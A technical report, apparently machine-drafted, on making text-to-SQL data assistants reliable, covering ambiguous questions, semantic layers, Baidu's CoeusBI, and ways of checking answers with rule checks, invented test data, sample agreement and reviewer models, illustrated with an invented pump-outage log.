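Databricks mostly relies on whoever sets up the assistant to tell it when to ask clarifying questions. Its *Curate an effective Genie Agent* recommends ending the general instructions with one that names the topic that should trigger a question, lists the details the user must supply, requires the assistant to ask before answering, and gives an example of what to ask.

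Instructing an assistant to ask users which column they mean doesn't always work. In *Improving Genie Space via text instructions*, a Genie user, michael365, reported telling the assistant to ask which column to use for "weight" or "volume", but it asked only sometimes. A Databricks employee replied that this can happen, especially when the rule exists only as plain text, and recommended SQL definitions and example queries where possible.

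Crossjoin's *Power BI Copilot AI Instructions and Dealing with Ambiguity* (2025) describes similar behavior in a Microsoft assistant. When asked how the number of sales had varied recently, Copilot chose the measure and the period itself. When told never to guess, it asked what "recently" meant but still chose the measure. A more explicit instruction made it ask about the measure some of the time, and a longer one worked much more reliably.

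For Fabric's data agent, Microsoft's *Best practices for configuring your data agent* also relies on instructions, which can cover key terms and the query logic for common questions. The agent can show at most 25 rows per reply, which may be too few to include every tied result. In one SpecBridge test, a request for the top 10 films by number of copies returns 10 rows, or 72 if the list includes every film tied for tenth place, which is more than Microsoft's agent could show in one reply.

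### Returning every reading

Since models can compute most of the readings they leave out, an assistant could show them all. Xu, Lin and Ma propose a method called Decide-Then-Answer:

1. The model lists the possible readings and writes each one out as a complete request. If it finds only one, a second call to the model answers it, and the process ends.
2. If it finds several, a separate call writes a query for each, up to a maximum of four.
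3. The database runs the queries. The software drops any that fail and shows identical results only once.
4. The user sees one answer, with the others as alternatives. If the user picks an alternative for further work, the software keeps the original request and adds the choice as one clause, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration."

They compared this with two simpler methods on 111 of the SpecBridge tests. One returns a single answer and states how it interpreted the question, as Snowflake's assistant does. The other calls the model once, with a prompt that allows several interpretations.

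| Method | Model | Open requests with both readings | Correct queries on specific requests | Calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| Single answer | GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 82.9% | 1.0 |
| One call, several readings | Sonnet 5.5 | 64 | 94.6% | 1.0 |
| One call, several readings | GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 83.3% | 1.0 |
| Decide-Then-Answer | Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 96.1% | 2.6 |
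| Decide-Then-Answer | GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 93.7% | 2.5 |

On 90 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA, Decide-Then-Answer found every reading for 32 with Sonnet and 37 with GPT-6 Sol, compared with 9 and 8 for single answers. The method is a clear improvement, but it still missed at least one reading on more than half of the questions.

In a simulated conversation, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 to 41 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question, and 15 to 22 fewer than giving a single answer. A single answer needed fewer messages than a clarifying question because the assistant often picks the right reading. However, the simulated user always noticed when the stated reading was not the intended one. A real user might skip the sentence about interpretation and act on the wrong figure, and this measure would count the missing correction as a saved message.

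Adding the user's choice as a clause also works better than rewriting the request. With the added clause, the models computed 80.7% of the chosen readings correctly, about as many as with the original specific requests. When a model rewrote the request instead, this fell by 8.5 to 10.5 points, depending on the prompt. The rewrite usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, most often a formula, an output column or a join. According to Xu, Lin and Ma, Cortex Analyst rewrites follow-up questions in this way.

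### When alternatives become a burden

Someone who wanted one number may not welcome three, especially if the question was clear. In the basic SpecBridge tests, each model wrongly called the tested choice open in at most one of 204 specific requests, although it offered alternatives on other points in 4 to 20 of them.

Methods that look harder for ambiguity also flag more clear questions as ambiguous. Decide-Then-Answer correctly found no open choice in 86% to 90% of specific requests, so users might see an unnecessary alternative in the other 10% to 14%. When Osés Grijalba and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label questions as ambiguous or clear, it caught 72% of the ambiguous ones, but 36% of the questions it flagged were clear.

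How annoying this is depends on how many questions are open. If a fifth are, the SpecBridge results imply that Decide-Then-Answer would give useful alternatives for about 13 of every 100 questions and unnecessary ones for up to about 10. If one in twenty is, the unnecessary alternatives would outnumber the useful ones by more than three to one. Hiding alternatives that give the same result reduces clutter.

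When two readings of a question give the same result, showing only one is safe for a single question but less safe for a report that runs every month. Liang and colleagues took 1,206 pairs of queries from AmbiQT, a benchmark of ambiguous database questions, and swapped two values in one column. In 424 pairs, the queries returned the same result before the swap and different results after it. Two readings of "average downtime" may likewise give the same result in March and different ones in April.

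SpecBridge tests one choice at a time, but a real question can leave several choices open at once. "Which pump was down longest?" has three possible measures, two ways to treat W8 and two ways to treat the blank in W5. These make 12 combinations, which give five different answers: A, B, C, A and C tied, or B and C tied. A list of all five would tell the manager very little.

Asking the manager which measure they mean leaves at most two possible answers. For the longest outage, B and C tie in every case. For the total, the answer is A, or A and C tied, depending on W8. For the average, it is B or C, depending on the blank. It therefore makes sense to ask about the choice that rules out the most answers and show any that remain. If managers ask the same question every week, the site can define "down longest" in advance so that they don't have to clarify it each time.

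## Limiting how the assistant may compute a figure

Defining "down longest" in advance helps only if the assistant uses that definition. A builder can put the definition in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or restrict the model so that it can't compute the figure any other way. Tighter restrictions prevent more wrong answers that show no sign of error, but they leave more questions unanswered.

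### Leaving the calculation to code

The mildest restriction is to send every aggregate and superlative question to code that runs on the full data. Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, compared this with direct reading on questions about athletes' medals. For direct reading, the model received the table and reasoned step by step. For SQL, it received only the structure of the database and some example queries for similar questions, and a database ran the query it wrote. These shares of the answers were exactly right:

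| Model | Method | Small tables | Large tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct reading | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | SQL | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Direct reading | 78% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | SQL | 75% | 72% |

The small tables averaged 54 words and the large ones only about 350. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably read tables of this size better. Still, SQL had no advantage on the small tables, and lost at most three points on the large ones. One question was which year the fencer Áron Szilágyi won the most gold medals. Direct reading gave 2020, while SQL gave the right answer, 2022.

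Kulkarni and colleagues also changed facts in the tables. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell from 70% to 49% with direct reading but only from 72% to 69% with SQL, so the model had probably answered some of the original questions from memory. Gemini, however, did better with direct reading than with SQL at every difficulty level, by about seven points on easy and hard questions and one point on medium ones. Some of the wrong queries returned one row when several were correct.

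SemEval-2025 Task 8, a competition on answering questions about real tables, had one version with whole tables and another with at most 20 rows per table. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (Evangelatos, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came first among those using proprietary models. The entry had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python code, then ran the code on the table. It answered 85.6% of questions correctly on whole tables and 87.9% on short ones. After people reviewed the marking, the scores were 89.9% and 88.9%, so table size made little difference.

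Evkarpidi and Tutubalina (2025) combined code with direct reading of the table in *Team Anotheroption at SemEval-2025 Task 8*. On 100 development questions, they scored 88% when two models wrote Python and a third chose between the answers. Adding SQL and a model that read the table left the score at 88%. Reading did help with questions that need interpretation, such as how many men took part in a competition when the table lists only names. A builder can get the same benefit by having a model label each record and then counting the labels with code.

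Code is still unreliable when the model writing it has too little information. Llama 3.1 405B answered 48% of Evangelatos and colleagues' questions correctly when given only a description of the task, and 80% when given column descriptions, sample rows and worked examples.

### One definition of total downtime

A semantic layer restricts the model further, because someone has already decided how to compute each figure. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes this layer as a formal mapping between business terms and database tables. The model matches the question to the defined terms, and software turns those terms into SQL. In the design from *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026), each term has a description for the model to read and an exact expression for the software to use.

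Suppose planners enter jobs in the outage log ahead of time, with the expected downtime, and set `status` to 'cancelled' if the work doesn't go ahead. W9 is a 300-minute shutdown of pump C, planned for 28 April and then cancelled. A simplified definition could look like this:

```
name: pump_outages
source: |
  SELECT DISTINCT ON (pump, started_at) *
  FROM outages
  WHERE status IS DISTINCT FROM 'cancelled'
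  ORDER BY pump, started_at, record
dimensions:
  - name: pump
    expr: pump
  - name: start_date
    expr: CAST(started_at AS date)
measures:
  - name: total_downtime
    description: Recorded minutes out of service.
                 Use for "down longest".
    expr: SUM(downtime_min)
  - name: unknown_lengths
    description: Outages with no recorded length.
                 Always show with total_downtime.
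    expr: COUNT(*) - COUNT(downtime_min)
```

`DISTINCT ON` keeps one row for each pump and start time. A pump can't go down twice at the same moment, so this removes W8 as a duplicate. The `WHERE` line removes W9 but keeps outages with no status. `SUM` skips the blank in W5, and the second measure counts it so that the answer still includes it.

The assistant no longer writes SQL. For a question about the period from 1 March to 6 May, it fills in a short request:

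```
measures: [total_downtime, unknown_lengths]
group_by: [pump]
filter: start_date from 2026-03-01 to 2026-05-06
sort: total_downtime, largest first
```

The software combines this request with the definition, writes the query and returns:

| Pump | Total downtime (minutes) | Outages of unknown length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 255 | 0 |
| C | 255 | 0 |
| B | 240 | 1 |

Pumps A and C tie, and the last column shows that pump B may have had more downtime than either. A model that summed `downtime_min` for each pump would have put pump C first with 555 minutes, more than half from work that never took place. The filter also includes all of 6 May, because `start_date` has no time of day.

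The model can still choose the wrong measure or the wrong dates. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which software gives the model a limited set of choices for each question. The model can pick from the set and quote words from the question, but it can't name a table, column or join.

A less strict alternative is to write the same decisions in a document and add it to the prompt. The model then has the right definition but may not use it.

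### How much accuracy definitions add

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell semantic layers. One of them, dbt Labs, asked 11 questions about an insurance database 20 times each, and *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) reports the results. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, three of the questions needed joins that the layer could not express.

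| Questions | Model | Free SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 within the layer's scope | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 8 within the layer's scope | GPT-5.3 Codex | 51.2% | 100% |
| 3 outside its scope | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 0% |
| 3 outside its scope | GPT-5.3 Codex | 100% | 0% |
| All 11, with three added tables | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 98.2% |
| All 11, with three added tables | GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1% | 100% |

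The three added tables were pre-built joins of some of the original ones, and they brought every question within the semantic layer's scope. They also raised the accuracy of free SQL from 64.5% to 90% for Sonnet and to 84.1% for GPT-5.3 Codex. For both models, this gain was larger than the further gain from the semantic layer. A site with badly organized tables may therefore get most of the benefit from reorganizing them, whether or not it adds a semantic layer.

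In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) tests his own design, but he works for Cox Automotive, a car-services company, not a seller of semantic layers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered questions about 271,718 vehicle-safety complaints, and Pillai wrote the reference queries by hand. The model got 65% right when given only the structure of the tables and 68% when given the definitions in the prompt. It got 100% when a program also checked each query against the definitions and sent back any that broke them.

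This comparison overstates the benefit of enforcement. The definitions in the prompt alone reduced the share of questions with a missing filter from 73% to zero. Accuracy stayed low partly because a third of the queries included complaints that the person asking was not allowed to see, and only the full system received the rule about access. Enforcement would add less where the database itself applies permissions, as in Databricks. In a separate test on invented data, the checking program sent back only 9 of 82 queries, so most of the improvement came from information the model had before it wrote a query.

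Weaker models gained less from enforcement. In repeated runs with full enforcement, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 got 97% right, GPT-5.2 83% and the open model Llama 3.3 70B 75%. On a harder set of questions, enforcement did not improve the accuracy of GPT-5.2 or Llama, although it still prevented every missing filter. It also used about four times as many tokens per question as free SQL.

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested whether giving models a document improves accuracy when nothing forces them to follow it. They work for Cube, another company that sells semantic layers. The document explained the formulas and quirks of a retail database in about 9,000 characters. It raised accuracy from 51% to 68% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from about 46% to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Without it, for example, models often added up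 daily stock counts, which overstated the stock about a thousandfold.

They also cite academic results that show effects of a similar size. On BIRD, one sentence of background per question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35% to 55% and that of human experts from 72% to 93%. Since the experts got 28% of the questions wrong without the background, a better model probably can't infer it either.

### Prepared views at Baidu

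When many people ask for similar figures, a builder can prepare more of the query in advance. A query template fixes everything except a few values, such as the pump and the month. A view is a stored query that the model can use like a table, so the model doesn't have to write any joins the view already contains.

CoeusBI, a system that thousands of people use at the Chinese search company Baidu, combines views with a fixed form for requests. Lian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoeusBI*, describe how it works:

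1. Before anyone asks a question, a model reads the table structures and company documents and describes what each table is for, what people ask about it and how it connects to others. From these descriptions it writes views that join the tables.
2. When a question arrives, a routing model decides whether it is new or a follow-up.
3. For a new question, a search finds the most suitable view and then the 50 most relevant columns in it.
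4. A model fills in a form with fields such as measure, grouping, filters, time range and sort order. For a follow-up, it edits the previous form instead. A request for a comparison with last week, for example, changes only the comparison field.
5. An ordinary program, the compiler, turns the form into SQL. The same form always gives the same query for a given view.

The form can't express every calculation, so experts add "virtual columns" to the views. One counts each daily user once, because models sometimes failed to remove duplicates. If CoeusBI can't process a question, an expert writes the query, and the system later uses that query to improve the views.

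Lian and colleagues compared CoeusBI with earlier systems, including MAC-SQL, SiriusBI and XiYan-SQL, in which a model writes the final SQL. The tests used 171 single questions and 62 conversations from Baidu, and the BIRD benchmark. On Baidu's data, three database administrators reviewed the answers that differed from the reference and could accept them by majority vote.

| System | Baidu, single questions | Baidu, conversations | BIRD |
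|---|---|---|---|
| CoeusBI | 86.5% | 83.3% | 71.4% |
| MAC-SQL | 59.1% | 43.8% | 60.1% |
| SiriusBI | 57.8% | 56.9% | 69.0% |
| XiYan-SQL | 42.7% | 28.5% | 73.3% |

XiYan-SQL did best on BIRD but worst of these four on Baidu's data, where one business line's views average 219 columns. CoeusBI's advantage there probably comes partly from the company knowledge built into its views, so the tests don't show how much comes from the form and the compiler.

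Lian and colleagues also tested CoeusBI on BIRD with parts removed. Without the form and the compiler, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 62.8%. Without the views and the column search, it fell to 23.7%, but this drop exaggerates what the views contribute. The form has no field for a join, and only about 23% of BIRD's questions can be answered without one, so CoeusBI could hardly have scored higher without the views. Giving the views to DIN-SQL, a system that writes free SQL, raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 63.4% on BIRD and from 6.0% to 23.5% on one Baidu business line.

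The column search also affected accuracy, which fell to 67.8% on Baidu's single questions with 10 columns instead of 50. For follow-up questions, editing the form was correct 83.3% of the time, compared with 74.3% for rewriting the question.

Models can also write views much faster than people. For one small BIRD database, three analysts needed about eight hours in total, while each model needed less than two minutes. The three models tested with these views averaged 76% accuracy without any views, 78% with the analysts' views and 80% with those written by the best model. These differences are small, and the analysts did not have the knowledge of Baidu's business that they would have had at work.

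In daily use, CoeusBI turns 95.3% of questions into a query that runs, and the rest go to experts. A query that runs can still return a wrong result. For instance, if the routing model mistakes a new question for a follow-up, the system may use a column with the right name from the wrong view.

### What the assistant must decline

A restricted assistant needs a way to say that a question is out of scope. Pillai's system can ask for clarification, or reject a question because a measure has no definition, a table doesn't exist, or the layer doesn't support the grouping. It chose the right response for 17 of 18 trap questions. Without any definitions, the same model chose correctly for 16, so a strong model already declines most of the obvious traps.

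Measures that sound reasonable but have no approved definition, such as year-over-year change, are harder to restrict. Pillai wrote 16 questions about such measures and left them off the system's list of things to refuse. In all three runs, Opus 4.8 invented a formula for year-over-year change. The checking program could verify the filters and permissions, but it left refusal to the model.

An engine that accepts only defined measures prevents invented formulas, but the model may then choose the nearest defined measure. If a manager asks which pump's downtime cost the most, and the site has no cost figures, ranking the pumps by minutes of downtime would give a wrong answer without warning. The assistant should reply that it has no definition of downtime cost, and offer total downtime or the number of outages as a different measure. It should also decline to explain why a pump fails so often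 if the log doesn't contain the reason, though it can list the recorded causes.

An assistant can also err by declining too readily. One of Pillai's comparison systems received only the tables a keyword search had found, and it rejected several answerable questions because the search had missed the right table. A refusal is therefore reliable only if the assistant has checked the complete list of measures.

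Some companies use free SQL for questions that the semantic layer can't answer. In the system that InfoQ describes, complex calculations go through the layer if it covers them, while simple exploratory questions go to free SQL. Ganz and Perigaud also recommend free SQL for exploration. This lets the assistant answer more questions, but switching to free SQL automatically after a refusal brings back the errors that the layer should prevent. At the least, the assistant has to tell the user that the figure doesn't follow an approved definition.

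### Upkeep and shared mistakes

Someone has to keep the definitions up to date. Anthropic's written guidance for its own data assistant became outdated so fast that accuracy fell by 30 points within a month. Snowflake, which sells a semantic layer, acknowledges in *The Agent Context Layer for Trustworthy Data Agents* that such definitions have been expensive to build and prone to drift, though it expects AI tools to make upkeep easier. At the company InfoQ describes, a model drafts definitions from existing queries and dashboards, and a data expert has to approve each draft. New definitions carry a beta label while experts use feedback from users to correct them.

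A mistake in a definition affects every answer that uses it. Suppose a new entry form leaves `started_at` blank. `DISTINCT ON` treats blanks as equal, so all of pump C's new outages are counted as one, and a date filter excludes even that one. Pump C would seem to have become much more reliable.

If a shared definition is wrong, the assistant, the dashboard and the monthly report all show the same wrong total, and their agreement makes it more convincing. If the assistant writes its own SQL instead, two managers might get different totals and question them. But with a shared definition, one correction fixes all three.

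### Whether stronger models still need a semantic layer

Models write much better SQL than they used to. On dbt Labs' original tables, free SQL was 33% correct with GPT-4 in 2023 and 65% correct with the two newer models in 2026. Some builders have concluded that a capable model with good documentation needs few restrictions.

The software company Vercel first gave its data agent a separate function for each metric, but found this brittle and let the agent query the database directly. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), Vercel replaced 18 specialized tools with one that runs ordinary file commands. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the agent ran 3.5 times as fast. Vercel removed most of the restrictions on the agent but kept the definitions in its Cube semantic layer, whose files the agent searches.

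OpenAI's internal agent also writes its own SQL, and The Decoder reports that the agent looks up official metric definitions in the company's messages and documents. But OpenAI's Emma Tang told VentureBeat that the model is often overconfident that it has found the right table. Her team had to instruct it to spend more time comparing tables before starting the analysis.

Software can write some of the definitions. Bodo, a company with a competing product, reports a perfect score on dbt Labs' 11 questions without a hand-built layer. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) agrees with dbt Labs that the table structure alone is not enough, but argues that people don't have to supply the rest by hand. Generating definitions automatically works for facts the software can find in the data, but not for unwritten rules such as leaving out drills.

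Stronger models therefore weaken the case for restricting every query, but they still need the site's definitions of its measures. Documenting those definitions may be enough for an analyst who is exploring the data and will read the SQL. It doesn't guarantee that the assistant will compute total downtime the same way next week. If the site uses that figure to decide which pump to overhaul, it should enforce its definition. It can start with a few such measures and let the model write its own SQL for everything else.

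## Checking an answer when the right one is unknown

Someone who asks which pump had the most downtime has no known right answer to compare the reply with, but the assistant can still check its answer in several ways before showing it. The checks that take the least effort use only the result. Others run a second query, and those that take the most effort call a model again or ask a person. These checks matter most when no enforced definition covers the question and the model writes its own SQL.

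### Suspicious results

If the database sorts blanks first, a query for the longest outage returns W5, which has no recorded duration. Software can reject any ranking whose top value is blank, provided the query returns the duration as well as the pump. It can also reject impossible values, such as a pump's downtime exceeding 96,480 minutes, the length of the period from 1 March to 6 May. Neither check catches the faulty join that counts W2 three times, because the incorrect total it gives for pump B, 720 minutes, is possible.

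A count of zero is suspicious too, though it may be right. Lee and Kim (2026) note in *SafeQL* that many benchmarks treat an empty result as an error even though the query may be correct. Running each condition separately helps to tell a correct zero from a wrong one. A query for pump C's outages in May returns zero, but the log has records for pump C and records for May, so the zero is believable. No record has the cause 'motor fault' in lower case, so a zero from that condition probably comes from the capitalization.

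### Records that refute the answer

A single larger record is enough to refute a claimed maximum. When the log stores downtime as text, the query for the longest outage returns W1, with 95 minutes. A second query can look for anything longer:

```
SELECT record, pump, downtime_min
FROM outages
WHERE CAST(downtime_min AS integer) > 95;
```

The check returns W2, W3, W7 and W8, so the answer is wrong. The check works only if it converts the text values to numbers. Without that conversion, PostgreSQL gives an error when comparing text with 95, which at least exposes the problem. SQLite treats the 95 as text too and finds nothing larger, so the wrong answer passes.

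Suppose the assistant names only W2 as having the longest downtime, at 240 minutes. Searching for `downtime_min >= 240` also finds W3, which is tied with it. Adding `OR downtime_min IS NULL` also finds W5, which has no recorded downtime and may have lasted longer than either.

The same check works for totals. When the query lacks `DESC`, the assistant reports that pump B has the most downtime, with 240 minutes. A search for pumps with a higher total finds A with 385 and C with 255. The sum of the three totals also rules out B. It is 880 minutes, so the largest total must be at least a third of that, or about 293.

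These checks don't help if both queries use the wrong column. If the model ranks the pumps by repair time (`duration_min`), pump B comes first, and a second query on that column finds no pump with more repair time. A program that builds the check by editing the model's query will use the same wrong column and leave out any filter the model left out. It should instead take the column and filters from the site's definition, where there is one.

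### Figures that have to agree

The counts for the three pumps must add up to the eight records in the log, and the pumps' downtime must add up to 880 minutes. After the faulty join with the table of spare parts, the downtime totals are 385, 720 and 255 minutes, which add up to 1,360. The extra 480 minutes come from two surplus copies of W2.

Counting rows reveals the problem more directly:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) AS joined_rows,
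       COUNT(DISTINCT o.record) AS outages
FROM outages o
LEFT JOIN parts p ON p.record = o.record;
```

This query returns 11 rows for 8 outages. If the join should only add information about each outage, the two numbers must be equal, and both must match the log. With a plain `JOIN`, the query returns 8 rows for 5 outages because it drops three outages that needed no parts and adds three surplus rows. A check that compared only the row count with the eight records in the log would miss both errors.

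Filters that split the log should also return every record between them. There are eight outages, but the `BETWEEN` query finds six up to 6 May and none from 7 May on. It misses W7 and W8, which began on the afternoon of 6 May. Of the three records for March, one is a drill with the status 'test', but `status <> 'test'` returns neither of the other two because their status is blank.

None of these checks detects a duplicate, because W8 adds the same amount to pump A's total as to the site's. They also don't detect the use of a wrong column. The repair times of 210, 380 and 25 minutes add up to 615, and a check that sums the same column will also get 615.

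Rule-based checks rarely reject correct work, but they can miss wrong answers. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tested rules that check whether a query applied the required filters and period and whether its result is empty or impossible. The rules rejected none of 140 correct queries. However, 14 of the 86 answers that passed on one set of questions were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed on another. The benchmark is small and artificial, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. The checks before and after execution also use the same definitions, so neither catches a mistake in a definition.

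### Running the query on invented data

A join that repeats an outage's row for each part it needed gives correct results until some outage needs a second part, so checks on current data may miss the fault. Testing on invented data can expose it earlier. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, tested sales queries after a company definition had changed, such as which month a refund belongs to. In 144 cases the query did not follow the definition, but in 63 of these it still returned the right value on the current data.

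Their software built small ledgers on which a right and a wrong query would give different results, such as one with a February refund for a January sale. Eight ledgers exposed 137 of the 144 faults and raised no false alarms on the 36 queries labeled as agreeing with the definition. For the outage log, a builder could make up test records that include an outage with two parts, a tie, a blank duration and an outage on the last afternoon of the period.

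This takes a separate program that computes the measure correctly, so it suits the few measures a site has already defined. A difference on extra data also does not always mean the answer is wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examined 521 answers that were right on a benchmark's own database but failed on additional test databases, and an audit found real errors in only 136. Many of these errors came from grouping by name instead of by a unique key. For example, a query that groups by pump name would combine two different pumps if two sites in the log each had a pump A.

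### Warning signals in SQLens

Gong and colleagues measured how well many such checks work on real generated queries. Their system, SQLens, uses 14 warning signals, nine from the database and five from a model. A signal's precision is the share of the queries it flags that are in fact wrong, and its coverage is the share of wrong queries that it flags. These are the results for several signals on queries from MAC-SQL, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model:

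| Signal | Precision, BIRD | Coverage, BIRD | Precision, Spider | Coverage, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result, or a column of only zeros or blanks | 100% | 7% | 59% | 14% |
| Condition that matches no rows | 76% | 8% | 53% | 4% |
| Join on unrelated columns | 93% | 2% | 100% | 4% |
| Join with more tables than needed | 62% | 10% | 39% | 6% |
| Model's review of the query | 65% | 8% | 31% | 12% |

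On BIRD, every query that returned an abnormal result was wrong, but only 40 of the 601 wrong queries returned one. Checking for unneeded tables flagged 61 wrong queries, more than any other signal, but also about 37 correct ones, because an extra table often leaves the result unchanged.

Most signals were less precise on Spider, partly because MAC-SQL got only 20% of its Spider queries wrong, compared with 40% on BIRD. When fewer queries are wrong, false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same. Precision will fall for the same reason at any site whose assistant improves.

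SQLens combines the signals by learning from how they agree with one another, so it needs no correct answers for training. Among the queries in the table, the combination flagged 45% of the wrong ones on BIRD and 32% on Spider.

It can also ask the model to repair a query, one problem at a time. Gong and colleagues compared this with simply asking the model to debug its query. On BIRD, the two methods fixed and broke these numbers of queries:

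| Queries from | Debugging prompt: fixed | Debugging prompt: broken | SQLens: fixed | SQLens: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22 | 21 | 66 | 16 |
| MAC-SQL | 39 | 27 | 78 | 18 |
| CHESS | 23 | 11 | 40 | 12 |

The debugging prompt was almost useless for queries from the plain prompt. SQLens did much better, but it broke one correct query for every three or four it fixed, and each of those now returns a wrong answer without warning. It also took about five model calls and up to 30 seconds, and Gong and colleagues intend it for debugging after the fact. In a live assistant, using the signals to withhold an answer is safer than letting a repair replace it without anyone seeing the change.

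### Agreement between answers

An assistant can have the model write several queries for the same question, with some randomness, and compare the results. Matching results make the answer somewhat more likely to be right. If the results differ, at least one query is wrong or is based on a different reading of the question.

How much more likely is in dispute. Among methods that use only a model's output, grouping queries by their results was the most reliable in Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, found it weaker than comparing the text of the queries. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions and took the most frequent one, which was right 45% of the time. The table gives the chance that each signal ranks a right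 query above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%:

| Signal | Right query ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 50.0% |
| Samples return the same result | 61.3% |
| Samples have the same text | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reviews the query | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o reviews the query | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the query | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 82.2% |

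The first row confirms that running without an error is no evidence of a right answer.

Agreement is more useful when a model reads the table itself. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) gave models the same table in four formats, including HTML and CSV. Accuracy was above 85% when all four answers agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did. On a harder benchmark, agreement between formats or samples ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% to 86% of the time. This is probably because errors in reading or adding vary between attempts, whereas a model that mistakes repair time for downtime will probably do so every time.

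Voting among several attempts helps less when the attempts share a wrong assumption. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions. If its errors were independent, three attempts would all be wrong on one question in 1,000. But if 60 of the 100 errors per 1,000 questions come from a rule the model has no way of knowing, such as that drills don't count as outages, all three attempts will give the same wrong answer to at least those 60 questions.

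Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again. In *SALUS* (2026), four agents running on Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all gave the same verdict on only 50.3% of benchmark questions. Rerunning each agent on a small sample changed its verdict 3% to 8% of the time.

According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), different models often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models should give the same wrong answer less often on database questions, because a total can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer can.

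Models that share a convention can still give the same wrong number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question to which all four models answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models agreed because they shared a habit of reporting energy per mole. If a question about downtime can be read two ways, four models may likewise all choose the reading the site doesn't use.

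### Models as reviewers

A reviewer model gets the question, the query and sometimes the result, and judges whether the query answers the question. The prompt can include a checklist. The one in *PV-SQL* (2026) covers filters, joins, the choice between `COUNT` and `COUNT(DISTINCT)`, and whether the sort order and limit suit a "top N" question. It also includes an instruction to flag only clear problems.

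In Richardson's tests, a reviewer was a better guide to whether an answer was correct than agreement between samples, and two reviewers from different companies were better than one because their errors overlapped less. Adding the table structure to a reviewer's prompt made no difference, but adding the background notes about the site that were supplied with each question raised its ranking accuracy from 69% to 72%.

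Reviewing is hard even for a strong current model. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge answers computed from 45,441 records of solar cells. The questions included maxima, counts and medians. A small open model had written the SQL, and 47% of its 755 answers were wrong. These are the shares of the wrong answers that Opus accepted:

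| What the reviewer saw | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 46.6% |
| Also the retrieved passages, the queries and their results | 26.0% |
| Question, answer and the reference answer | 0.8% |

When Opus could see the queries, it detected faults such as a mean used in place of a median and a filter that included the wrong materials. But it also rejected 24% of the right answers. If the assistant had shown only the answers Opus accepted, it would have shown about 394, of which 93 would have been wrong. The error rate would have fallen from 47% to 24%, but the assistant would have withheld almost half of all answers.

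Using a weak model to review answers can be worse than not reviewing them. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a GPT-4o-mini reviewer that a company was already using. They chose 234 queries, mostly ones the reviewer had flagged as wrong. It had flagged 148 of the 192 that people judged correct, mainly because a preview of the query result contained the income codes "E" and "z", which it treated as invalid. Without the preview, it flagged only 7% of the correct queries but missed 60% of the wrong ones, up from 14%.

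On a random sample, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3.6-27B agreed with people far more closely than GPT-4o-mini did. Adding GPT-4o-mini to a stronger reviewer made the verdicts worse, because the stronger one was right in 142 of their 154 disagreements. Three capable reviewers worked better together when all three had to agree on a verdict. They settled 89.7% of cases and left the rest to people, and most of the improvement came from not deciding those harder cases.

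Asking a model to check its own finished analysis is riskier still. Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to verify their answers for a presentation to executives. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a conclusion that had the facts backwards, and in another it changed a right answer to a wrong one. These are only a handful of cases, but they match Gong and colleagues' tests, in which the debugging prompt broke many queries.

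### Stated confidence

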